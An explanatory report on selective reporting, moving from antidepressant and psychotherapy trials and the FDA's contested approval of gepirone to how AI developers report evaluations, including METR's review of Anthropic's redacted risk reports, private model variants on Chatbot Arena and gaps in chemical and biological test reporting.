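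These drugs treat different conditions, so the study has no average effect size to compare with those for psychiatric drugs. But it does show that omissions and altered conclusions also occur outside psychiatry.

McGauran and colleagues cite a study of 90 new drugs in which only 43% of more than 900 trials had been published. Rising and colleagues probably found a higher rate because they counted only trials that the FDA had used to judge efficacy. McGauran and colleagues also found examples of reporting bias in 40 conditions, and some of these examples involved surgery or diagnostic tests. They collected known cases, so their list shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it happens.

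### Psychotherapy trials with public funding

Drug companies have a commercial reason to hide failed trials. *Is there an excess of significant findings in published studies of psychotherapy* points out that this reason wouldn't seem to apply to psychotherapy, so psychotherapy is a useful test of whether commercial motives are to blame when failed trials go unpublished.

Psychotherapists don't need FDA approval to offer a therapy, so the FDA has no files on psychotherapy trials. Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, used the grant records of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) instead. The NIH awards grants before anyone knows the results, so its records, like the FDA's, include disappointing trials.

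The team screened 4,073 grants from 1972 to 2008 and found 55 that had led to trials of psychotherapy for adults with major depression. They then searched for matching articles and asked the investigators about the rest. Thirteen of the 55 (24%) had no published article, compared with 31% of the older antidepressant trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Investigators shared their data for 11 of the 13 unpublished trials. Six of these trials compared therapy with a control condition, such as usual care or a placebo pill, and their average effect size was 0.20, compared with 0.52 in 20 published trials. The difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.07), so the evidence that psychotherapy trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published is only suggestive.

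Driessen and colleagues combined the published and unpublished trials and got an average effect of 0.39, a quarter lower than the published average. That drop is probably too large, because the unpublished trials had 16% of the patients but about 40% of the weight in the statistical model. Weighting the two groups' averages by their precision in the usual way gives roughly 0.46. On that estimate, leaving out the unpublished trials had inflated the effect by about 0.06, the same as for the older antidepressants.

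Weak effects and small trials would produce roughly this result. Psychotherapy seems to have a larger effect than antidepressants, although some of its control groups got no treatment, which makes it look better than a comparison with placebo would. But the published trials averaged only 42 patients per group. A trial of that size needs an effect of about 0.43 to reach significance, so about half of them should fail to reach it.

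A grant list has several disadvantages compared with the FDA's files:

- The NIH had kept only a handful of the protocols from before 2000, and no agency had reanalysed the results. The team therefore couldn't tell whether the published articles had switched outcomes or analyses, which caused about two-fifths of the inflation for antidepressants. The true effect of psychotherapy may be lower than either estimate.
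- The researchers depended on the investigators for unpublished results. One refused to share data for fear of losing the chance to publish, and another had not kept data from more than 25 years earlier.
- Grant summaries can be incomplete. The team's search missed one eligible trial because the summary mentioned only a different study under the same grant.
- The list covers only research that the US government paid for.

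Poor quality doesn't seem to explain why the 13 trials went unpublished. About one in five of both the published and the unpublished trials met all four of the team's quality criteria. The comparison slightly favored the unpublished trials, because the raters marked published articles down for any missing information but could ask the investigators of unpublished trials for it.

Investigators had submitted two of the 13 trials to a journal, and both were rejected. They never submitted six others, and the team couldn't establish what happened with the remaining five. Some investigators said their findings weren't interesting enough, and others had been busy or had run into practical problems. Driessen and colleagues doubt that anyone was trying to suppress unfavorable results, since most researchers would gain more from another publication than they would lose from a null result.

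Commercial motives are therefore not the only cause of missing trials. They may still affect how often researchers present a failed trial as a success, which the grant records can't show. At the time of the study, the NIH required free public access to articles on research it funded, but this rule didn't apply to unpublished trials.

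## Gepirone and the FDA's rejection letters

The FDA's files list failed trials more reliably than grant records do, but officials who read the same file can still disagree about whether a drug works. FDA officials disagreed for years about gepirone (Exxua), an antidepressant that did significantly better than placebo in only two of 13 trials. The agency rejected it four times between 1999 and 2007, then approved it in 2023, although nobody had run a new trial of its benefits in adults in the meantime.

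*Assessing Drug Efficacy After Multiple Negative Trials*, by Turner and colleagues (*JAMA Psychiatry*, June 2026), recounts this history, and epocrates summarizes the paper in *When two positive trials outweigh a dozen negatives* (2026). Many of the FDA's letters and memos are also public, so outsiders can follow the argument in detail.

### Four rejections and an approval

Bristol-Myers began developing gepirone in the 1980s. Patients tolerated the original immediate-release version poorly, so the company switched to an extended-release one. It stopped all its gepirone trials in 1992 for business reasons. Fabre-Kramer, a company in Houston, acquired the rights, passed them to Organon in 1998 and took them back in 2005.

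| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1999 | The FDA refuses to review Organon's application |
| March 2002 | It rejects a second version, which has one positive trial of the extended-release drug |
| June 2004 | It rejects a third version, which adds a relapse-prevention trial |
| November 2007 | It rejects Fabre-Kramer's version, which adds a second positive trial |
| December 2015 | An advisory committee of outside experts votes 9 to 4 that the company hasn't shown that the drug works |
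| March 2016 | John Jenkins, head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, grants the company's appeal |
| August 2016 | Janet Woodcock, director of the FDA's drug centre, upholds that decision |
| September 2023 | The FDA approves the drug, after the company supplies heart-safety studies and manufacturing data |

In 1999, Organon relied heavily on a trial at two US centres. The protocol called for analysing both centres together, and in that analysis gepirone didn't beat placebo. But Organon submitted the results from one centre as a positive trial. The FDA (2015) explains in a briefing document for its advisory committee that the company hadn't made the analysis plan clear beforehand.

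The relapse-prevention trial had similar problems. All the patients first took gepirone, and those who recovered were randomly assigned to continue it or switch to placebo. The trial looked positive in Organon's analysis, which left out 32 patients. When the FDA's statisticians included them, the result was no longer significant. In 2007, Fabre-Kramer submitted a new analysis that excluded 40 patients, but by then the company had been able to see for several years which treatment each patient had received. The FDA didn't accept the new analysis either.

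Turner and colleagues had found similar changes of analysis in journal articles. Such changes didn't work with gepirone, because the FDA's reviewers had the protocols and could redo the calculations.

The total depends on which trials are included. The 13 are 12 short-term trials and the relapse-prevention trial, all of the extended-release drug in adults. FDA's *NDA Multidisciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2023) counts 17 controlled trials, of which the same two were positive. The extra four are probably two trials of doses too low to work and two in children and adolescents. At least ten other placebo-controlled trials tested the immediate-release version, and the FDA accepted one as positive.

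### The same trials, counted two ways

When a trial includes an established drug and neither drug beats placebo, the FDA calls the trial "failed" and doesn't hold it against the new drug. If only the established drug beats placebo, the trial is "negative" and does count. FDA reviewers and Woodcock sorted gepirone's 13 trials differently:

| Type of trial | Number | FDA reviewers | Woodcock |
|---|---|---|---|
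| Short-term, gepirone significantly better than placebo | 2 | Positive | Positive |
| Short-term, no established drug for comparison | 3 | Negative | Negative |
| Short-term, with an established drug, completed | 3 | Negative | Failed |
| Short-term, with an established drug, stopped early | 1 | Negative | Not counted |
| Other short-term trials stopped early | 3 | Failed | Not counted |
| Relapse prevention | 1 | Negative | Negative |

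The reviewers therefore counted eight negative trials and Woodcock counted four.

Most of the difference comes from the three completed trials that included an established drug. The primary outcome in their protocols was the 25-item Hamilton scale or another depression scale. On those scales, neither gepirone nor the established drug beat placebo, so the trials had failed by the FDA's definition. When the reviewers reanalysed the trials with the 17-item Hamilton scale, the established drug did significantly better than gepirone in all three. In one trial, 57% of patients on fluoxetine responded, compared with 45% on placebo and 42% on gepirone. The reviewers concluded that the trials could detect a working antidepressant and that gepirone had not performed like one.

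The reviewers had switched the outcome after seeing the results, a practice Turner and colleagues criticized companies for. They had a reasonable motive, since they wanted one measure for all 12 short-term trials and nine of those had used the 17-item scale as a primary outcome. But a company could make the same argument for a switch that helped its drug. Jenkins thought such analyses could only suggest hypotheses, and Woodcock went back to the outcomes in the protocols.

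Woodcock also objected to the whole practice of setting failed trials aside. In the FDA's *Center Director Decisional Memo*, she cites 46 trials that each compared two drugs, both now approved, with placebo. In 63% of them, at least one of the drugs did not beat placebo by a statistically significant margin. An established drug's failure is therefore too common to show that a particular trial was flawed. The practice is also one-sided, because the FDA still counts a trial as a success if the new drug beats placebo and the established drug doesn't. A trial's inability to detect a working drug thus matters only when the new drug fails.

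### The FDA's case for approval

Jenkins and Woodcock relied mainly on the two positive trials, which had P values of 0.018 and 0.013 on the primary outcomes in their protocols. Neither the law nor the FDA's guidance specifies how many negative trials would outweigh two positive ones. Trials of approved antidepressants fail about half the time, so some failures were expected. Gepirone also did at least numerically better than placebo in many of its unsuccessful trials.

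They also thought the two successes were unlikely to be flukes. If a drug were useless, the chance of at least two successes would be about 2% in nine trials, the number the reviewers counted, and about 4% in all 13. The reviewers thought the chance should be close to 0.06%, as it would be for two successes in two trials, but Jenkins thought even 4% was low.

 To judge gepirone, one also has to know how often a drug that works would end up with only two successes. The table below gives the chance of exactly two, depending on which short-term trials count:

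| Short-term trials counted | Useless drug (2.5% of trials succeed) | Weak drug (20% succeed) | Typical antidepressant (50% succeed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Woodcock) | 0.6% | 20% | 31% |
| 9 (FDA reviewers) | 1.9% | 30% | 7% |
| All 12 | 3.2% | 28% | 1.6% |

How effective gepirone looks depends heavily on which trials are counted. It looks like a typical antidepressant on Woodcock's count but a weak one on the reviewers', with an effect size of roughly 0.15 assuming about 110 patients per group in each trial. If all 12 trials count equally, a useless drug would produce this record more often than a typical antidepressant would, although equal counting is unfair to gepirone because four of the trials stopped early. A useless drug is not the best explanation on any of these counts.

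Jenkins and Woodcock both preferred meta-analysis to counting trials, because counting ignores the size of each trial's effect. At the committee meeting, an adviser to Fabre-Kramer had combined all 12 short-term trials and got P = 0.09. When the adviser kept only patients above a minimum severity that depression trials often require, P fell to 0.021. Jenkins found this reassuring, but the significant result again depended on choosing, after the trials were over, which patients to include.

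Woodcock accepted that gepirone might be less effective than some other antidepressants, but argued that it would still be useful because patients differ in which drugs help them and which side effects they can tolerate. David Pickar, a psychiatrist who served on the 2015 committee, told PsychiatryOnline that "the FDA eventually got it right".

### The critics' reply

Robert Temple, a senior FDA official who had signed the earlier rejection letters, appealed Jenkins's decision. According to Woodcock's memo, Temple worried that a company could keep running trials until two succeeded by chance. He also warned that approving an ineffective drug for a disease as serious as depression could do real harm. Woodcock discussed this with him and didn't change her mind. The 2023 review team didn't reopen the question, citing the 2016 decision.

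Turner and colleagues focus on the size of the benefit. They found that the company's own meta-analysis gave an advantage over placebo of about half a point on the Hamilton depression scale, which wasn't statistically significant (quoted in The People's Pharmacy's *FDA Drug Approval Standards*). In the two positive trials the advantage was about 2.5 points, according to *Gepirone (EXXUA)*, an article in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had urged the FDA in 2015 not to approve the drug without more evidence.

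With a standard deviation of 8 points, the 2.5-point benefit in the two positive trials is an effect size of 0.31, the same as the average Turner and colleagues found for the older antidepressants. The half-point benefit across all the trials is an effect size of about 0.06. A doctor who knows only about the two positive trials would therefore think gepirone works about as well as the older antidepressants, while the full set of trials suggests a benefit about a fifth as large.

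The critics seem right that gepirone's benefit is probably very small, but Jenkins and Woodcock may be right that it isn't zero. The law requires that a drug work but sets no minimum benefit. People who want approval to mean that a drug helps noticeably will object to the decision however complete the file is.

### What the label leaves out

The FDA-approved label describes two eight-week trials in adults, both positive. Turner and colleagues report that the label doesn't mention the other efficacy trials or the small combined benefit. The FDA's 2023 review states that the label would also leave out the results of the relapse-prevention trial and the two trials in young people, although none of those trials had shown a benefit.

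The label includes two successful trials. For each, another trial with an identical protocol did not produce a significant result (P = 0.2 in one of them).

This is selective reporting in a document that the FDA approved, and it reaches more doctors than the FDA's review does. The People's Pharmacy points out that busy clinicians rely on labels and on reference works that draw on them. It also cites surveys from Turner and colleagues' article in which 70% of physicians believed that FDA approval requires a clinically significant benefit, not just a statistically significant one.

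Turner and colleagues want labels to report every adequate and well-controlled trial. Even one sentence on gepirone's label giving the number of trials and their combined result would be a big improvement.

### How unusual gepirone is

Ahn-Horst and colleagues looked at the evidence behind 16 psychiatric drugs that the FDA approved from January 2013 to October 2024. Craven (2025), in *Study finds variation in evidence for FDA approval of novel psychiatric drugs*, reports that the FDA had judged 45 of the 73 trials positive (62%). For three drugs, fewer than half were positive:

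- Brexpiprazole, for schizophrenia and as an add-on treatment for depression, had 3 of 7.
- Pimavanserin, for psychosis in Parkinson's disease, had 1 of 4.
- Gepirone had 2 of 12.

Without gepirone, the overall share would be 70%. The FDA approved three of the 16 drugs on a single pivotal trial.

Gepirone is an extreme case, but the FDA had already approved another antidepressant, vilazodone, that had more unsuccessful trials than successful ones by Turner and colleagues' count. The FDA told the 2015 committee that it had approved two antidepressants with as many unsuccessful trials as successful ones, and that gepirone was different because it had more unsuccessful ones. The agency may have left some of vilazodone's five negative trials out of this comparison.

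Another recent dispute concerns Auvelity, a combination of dextromethorphan and bupropion that the FDA approved for depression in 2022. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), Kennedy argues that the agency judged the drug's ASCEND trial negative, while the *American Journal of Psychiatry* published it as clearly positive. Kennedy, a physician who has also published a letter about the trial in that journal, spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, which few doctors could do for even one drug they prescribe.

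### What companies said about their rejections

The FDA attached gepirone's rejection letters to the 2015 briefing document, so outsiders could read them before the drug was approved, which was unusual. When the FDA finishes reviewing an application and can't approve it in its present form, it now sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Until 2025, it normally published these letters only if it later approved the drug. For other rejected drugs, the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

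FDA staff checked how reliable those announcements were. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 were for ordinary drugs and 13 for biological products (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). The staff divided each letter into separate statements about what was wrong, then looked for the same points in the company's press release.

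Of the 687 statements in the letters, 93 (14%) had a match in a press release, according to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*. Some news reports garbled this figure. PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* (2015), for example, describes it as the share of cases in which a company's account fully matched the FDA's. It also gives some results for whole letters:

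- For 18% of the letters, the company issued no press release.
- For another 21%, the press release matched none of the FDA's statements.
- When the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, as it did in 32 letters, 59% of companies disclosed this.

Companies were barely more open about the problems that matter most to patients than about the rest. They disclosed 16% of the statements about efficacy (30 of 191) and 15% of those about safety (22 of 150), compared with 12% of all others (41 of 346). The overall rate of 14% would be less alarming if companies had left out only minor manufacturing problems, which they could reasonably omit from a press release.

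Lurie told The Rheumatologist that the press releases left out most findings linking a drug to higher mortality, and that only a minority made clear that the company couldn't yet sell the drug. Doshi (2015) points out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company released its letter. The FDA also kept the letters confidential, so outsiders couldn't check how Lurie and colleagues had matched the press releases to the letters.

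### The letters released since 2025

On 10 July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters online and called this "radical transparency". The letters concerned applications from 2020 to 2024 for products the agency later approved. Most were already on the FDA's website (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*). Readers previously had to look for them in each product's approval package (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*), so the new database made them easier to find. The agency removed trade secrets and other confidential information from the letters (Goodwin, 2025, *FDA's Push for Radical Transparency*).

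The second release was more important. On 4 September 2025, the FDA published 89 letters that it had not previously made public. They dated from 2024 onwards and concerned applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) describes this as the first time the FDA had made letters for unapproved products public. The agency also promised to release new letters promptly.

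It's unclear how well the FDA has kept that promise. In August 2026, the web page for the database, FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, still described the most recent letters as dating from 2025, though the description may have been out of date. The agency may also add older letters from its archives, according to the page.

Even a complete set of letters wouldn't allow a comparison like the one Turner and colleagues made in 2008. Researchers would also need the FDA's reviews, which the agency generally doesn't publish for rejected drugs.

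### What the comparisons can't see

The published comparisons of FDA files with journals therefore have several blind spots, and gepirone's history illustrates most of them:

- **Drugs that the FDA never approved.** If Fabre-Kramer had given up after the 2007 rejection, doctors could still have read journal articles on the two positive trials, from 2003 and 2008. They would probably have had no FDA review to compare them with.
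- **Trials run after approval.** Fabre-Kramer has agreed to run another relapse-prevention trial of gepirone. Its results can't be in the file that led to the approval, so researchers will have to look for them elsewhere, such as on ClinicalTrials.gov.
- **Redacted passages.** In the minutes of a 2017 meeting, the FDA tells Fabre-Kramer that its heart-rhythm data are inadequate and starts to list the deficiencies. The public version leaves the list blank.
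- **Trials that companies don't submit.** The FDA met gepirone's developers in 1994 to discuss what evidence they would need, but first became aware of the many negative trials of the immediate-release version in 1998. Those trials did reach the file in the end. A trial that never does leaves no trace for researchers to find.

*The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) reports that the European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, while the FDA rarely published its own at that time.

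## AI developers' reports compared with fuller records

The FDA's file on a drug has gaps, but it usually lists trials that the journals leave out. Nobody keeps a comparable list of the tests, called evaluations, that AI developers run on their own models. Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it behaves. One might be a set of biology questions with known answers, or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. Developers publish some of the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, usually when they release the model. They decide which evaluations to run, how often to repeat them and which results to publish.

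A high score in programming helps to sell a model, while a low score on questions about biological weapons suggests that it is safe to release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer can get a reassuringly low score by reporting results only for the version of the model with its safeguards switched on. The model then looks less dangerous than it will be if users find a way around the safeguards.

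### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

The closest match to an FDA review comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026 it read the private version of a report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published in redacted form.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers from the company's models, including that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software and that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

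The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

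The public sentence was closer to spin than to a missing trial. It was true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of 1.3, and readers could not have known that the company thought the real figure might be above 2.

The difference mattered because Anthropic was close to a limit it had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

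METR had found a smaller problem in Anthropic's previous report, from February. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. Someone with only the published summary couldn't have spotted the miscount. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was too small. In May, it concluded that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but it accepted that the risk was very low based on other evidence, including its own tests.

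### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

METR then studied the underlying question itself. Its staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

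The record was much fuller than anything in a model report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, forecasts for a future model and internal models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models itself, so it was checking results that other people had produced, as an outside reader of an FDA review does.

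Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the actual speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

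Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest unreleased models to the trend raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. He thinks that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The missing models biased the public record much as missing trials do, though companies have many reasons for not releasing a model other than hiding a result.

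Anthropic's August claim was about how much AI speeds up research. The November estimate compares the pace of progress with an earlier period, and AI is only one reason for the change, so the estimate does not by itself refute the claim. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now 2.0 times as fast as before, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Counting any help AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise that figure. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore have been correct even in November. The private version, where Anthropic was less confident, is better evidence that the August report understated AI's effect.

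### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and indicate which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

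The company told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

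A committee of the British parliament asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the unredacted report or the omitted information. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

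Byrne seems right about that, since METR is also an outside organisation and Anthropic trusted it with the same material. A committee may be more likely to leak than a small team of evaluators, but White didn't make that argument in the letter. The reason for not publishing the material is more persuasive. A detailed account of how one company speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same, which would be counterproductive if the worry is that AI research is moving too fast.

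There's no sign that Anthropic chose the redactions to make itself look better. It let METR publish a conclusion that many readers found alarming, and Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence strengthened the case for acceleration. METR is more cautious, saying that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Nobody else can settle whether it strengthened the case without seeing it.

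The terms of access have varied even between METR's reviews of the same company:

| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Could edit METR's summary |
| October 2026 | The internal version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
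| November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

The September row refers to METR's (2026) summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card. The October row refers to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change any conclusions.

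A drug company has to give the FDA its data and can't edit the agency's review, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could decline individual requests. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions in November, but the arrangement depends on a company inviting evaluators in, which a company with more to hide probably wouldn't do.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-known case of developers choosing among their own results involves Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Developers often quote a model's rating when they launch it.

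In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a handful of developers could test several private variants of a model on the site before release, then withdraw the scores they didn't want. The researchers collected contests from the site, asked the anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

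The fuller record here is the operator's database, which holds every vote on every variant. The operator can see all of it, and a developer can see how its own variants did. Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but couldn't see their scores, so they couldn't compare Meta's published results with the full record, as Turner and colleagues did for each antidepressant. Some members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

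Besides selection, the researchers described an advantage in access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. Developers can train on this data, and in the researchers' experiments even a limited amount more than doubled a model's performance on questions like the ones visitors ask. Such training makes a model better at the Arena, but not necessarily at anything else.

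Meta promoted Llama 4 with a high Arena rating for an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that people could not download. The downloadable version ranked about 30 places lower when Arena added it. A comparable case would be a company publishing a trial of one formulation and then selling another, but the antidepressant trials include no exact parallel.

### How the best of several equal variants gets a higher score

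Suppose a developer makes several variants, each with a true rating of 1,300. The ratings on the site come from a limited number of votes, so they vary by chance. If each variant gets 1,200 votes against opponents of equal strength, its measured win rate will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating will typically be off by about 10 points.

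The developer publishes only the highest:

| Equal variants tested | Average rating of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,306 |
| 5 | 1,312 |
| 10 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 1,320 |

Testing 27 equally good variants adds about 20 points. A model with a true 20-point advantage would win about 53% of its contests, so visitors would hardly notice the difference, but 20 points can still move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points, which is not surprising with this much noise.

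In practice variants do differ, so choosing the best one is partly sensible product development. If the variants' true ratings also vary by about 10 points, the best of ten will look about 22 points better than the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. Readers can't tell from a published rating how much of it is luck.

The antidepressant articles that led with whichever outcome looked best had the same problem. Unlike a finished trial, though, a leaderboard keeps collecting votes, which can correct the rating. If the best of ten variants starts at 1,315 and then receives 12,000 new votes, its combined rating will fall to about 1,301. By then the developer has already announced the higher figure, and new votes correct the rating only if the site keeps testing the variant that the developer released.

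### The operator's reply

The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, said the study contained factual errors and misleading statements. It argued that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a developer that submits more than its competitors isn't treating them unfairly. It also defended testing before release as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer.

That answers a complaint about fairness between developers, but not the complaint about bias. If every developer tested 27 variants and published only the best, the competition would be fair, but all the ratings would be too high.

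The operator had tightened its rules a few weeks before the study came out, when it said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 on the leaderboard was a customised version. Later in 2025 it began selling evaluations to companies, including some of the AI developers it ranks, which gives outsiders more reason to want a public count of the private tests.

McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as an example of companies testing multiple variants to fit a particular benchmark. They also mention another form of selection, in which a company compares its model with competitors' outdated scores. Both examples come from general tests of ability, and McCaslin and colleagues write only that similar concerns might arise in future safety testing.

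### What three model reports left out

For tests of dangerous abilities, the best evidence is about how much developers explain. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to produce STREAM, a checklist of what a model report should include about chemical and biological tests. It covers details such as how many items a test had, how the developer graded the answers, how human experts scored and which result would have changed the developer's mind. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test was good.

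In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they weren't neutral about whether its criteria were the right ones.

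The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a single test. The reports varied a lot:

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one laboratory test, 8 of 22 on another test |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

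The omissions could change how a reader understood the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test.

OpenAI's report on o3 used the easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer instead of all of them. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

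In a drug article, a switch of method that hid an unwelcome result would look suspicious. There is a more innocent explanation here, because SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had made a different test harder, which a developer trying to hide progress would have had little reason to do.

Anthropic's report included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning. Developers have a good reason not to publish questions like these in full, so STREAM lets them show sensitive details to an independent third party and publish that party's confirmation. Reed and colleagues counted an omission as acceptable if the report included this confirmation.

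The comparison measures incomplete reporting, which is different from choosing what to report according to the results. Turner and colleagues could show selection because they knew how the missing trials had turned out. Reed and colleagues had only the published reports, and a developer may leave out the number of questions whether its model does well or badly. But incomplete reporting makes selection harder to detect, because a reader who isn't given the number of runs can't tell whether a score is a typical result or the best of ten.

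These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, and the researchers excluded companies that had published too little to assess. Reporting across the industry was therefore probably worse. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and newer models have since replaced the ones they describe, so the scores don't measure how developers report now.

### Why nobody can calculate an overall rate

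The FDA's list included 36 unsuccessful antidepressant trials, so Turner and colleagues could report that 22 of them went unpublished. Nobody has a comparable total for AI evaluations. METR saw a great deal of one company's data, but it was studying the pace of research and wasn't matching tests to publications. The Arena study counted variants but did not have their scores.

The 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic gave METR for Mythos 5.1 are the closest equivalent to the FDA's list of trials. But Anthropic supplied them after the benchmarks had been run, whereas a drug company has to tell the FDA about a trial before starting it.

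Even with full access, it would be hard to decide what to count. A drug trial takes months and has a protocol, so there's rarely any doubt about whether it happened. An AI developer can rerun a test overnight with different instructions, more attempts or a slightly different version of the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) notes that organisations use different protocols, attempt limits and grading methods. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, it's hard to tell whether a poor result was a real failure or due to chance.

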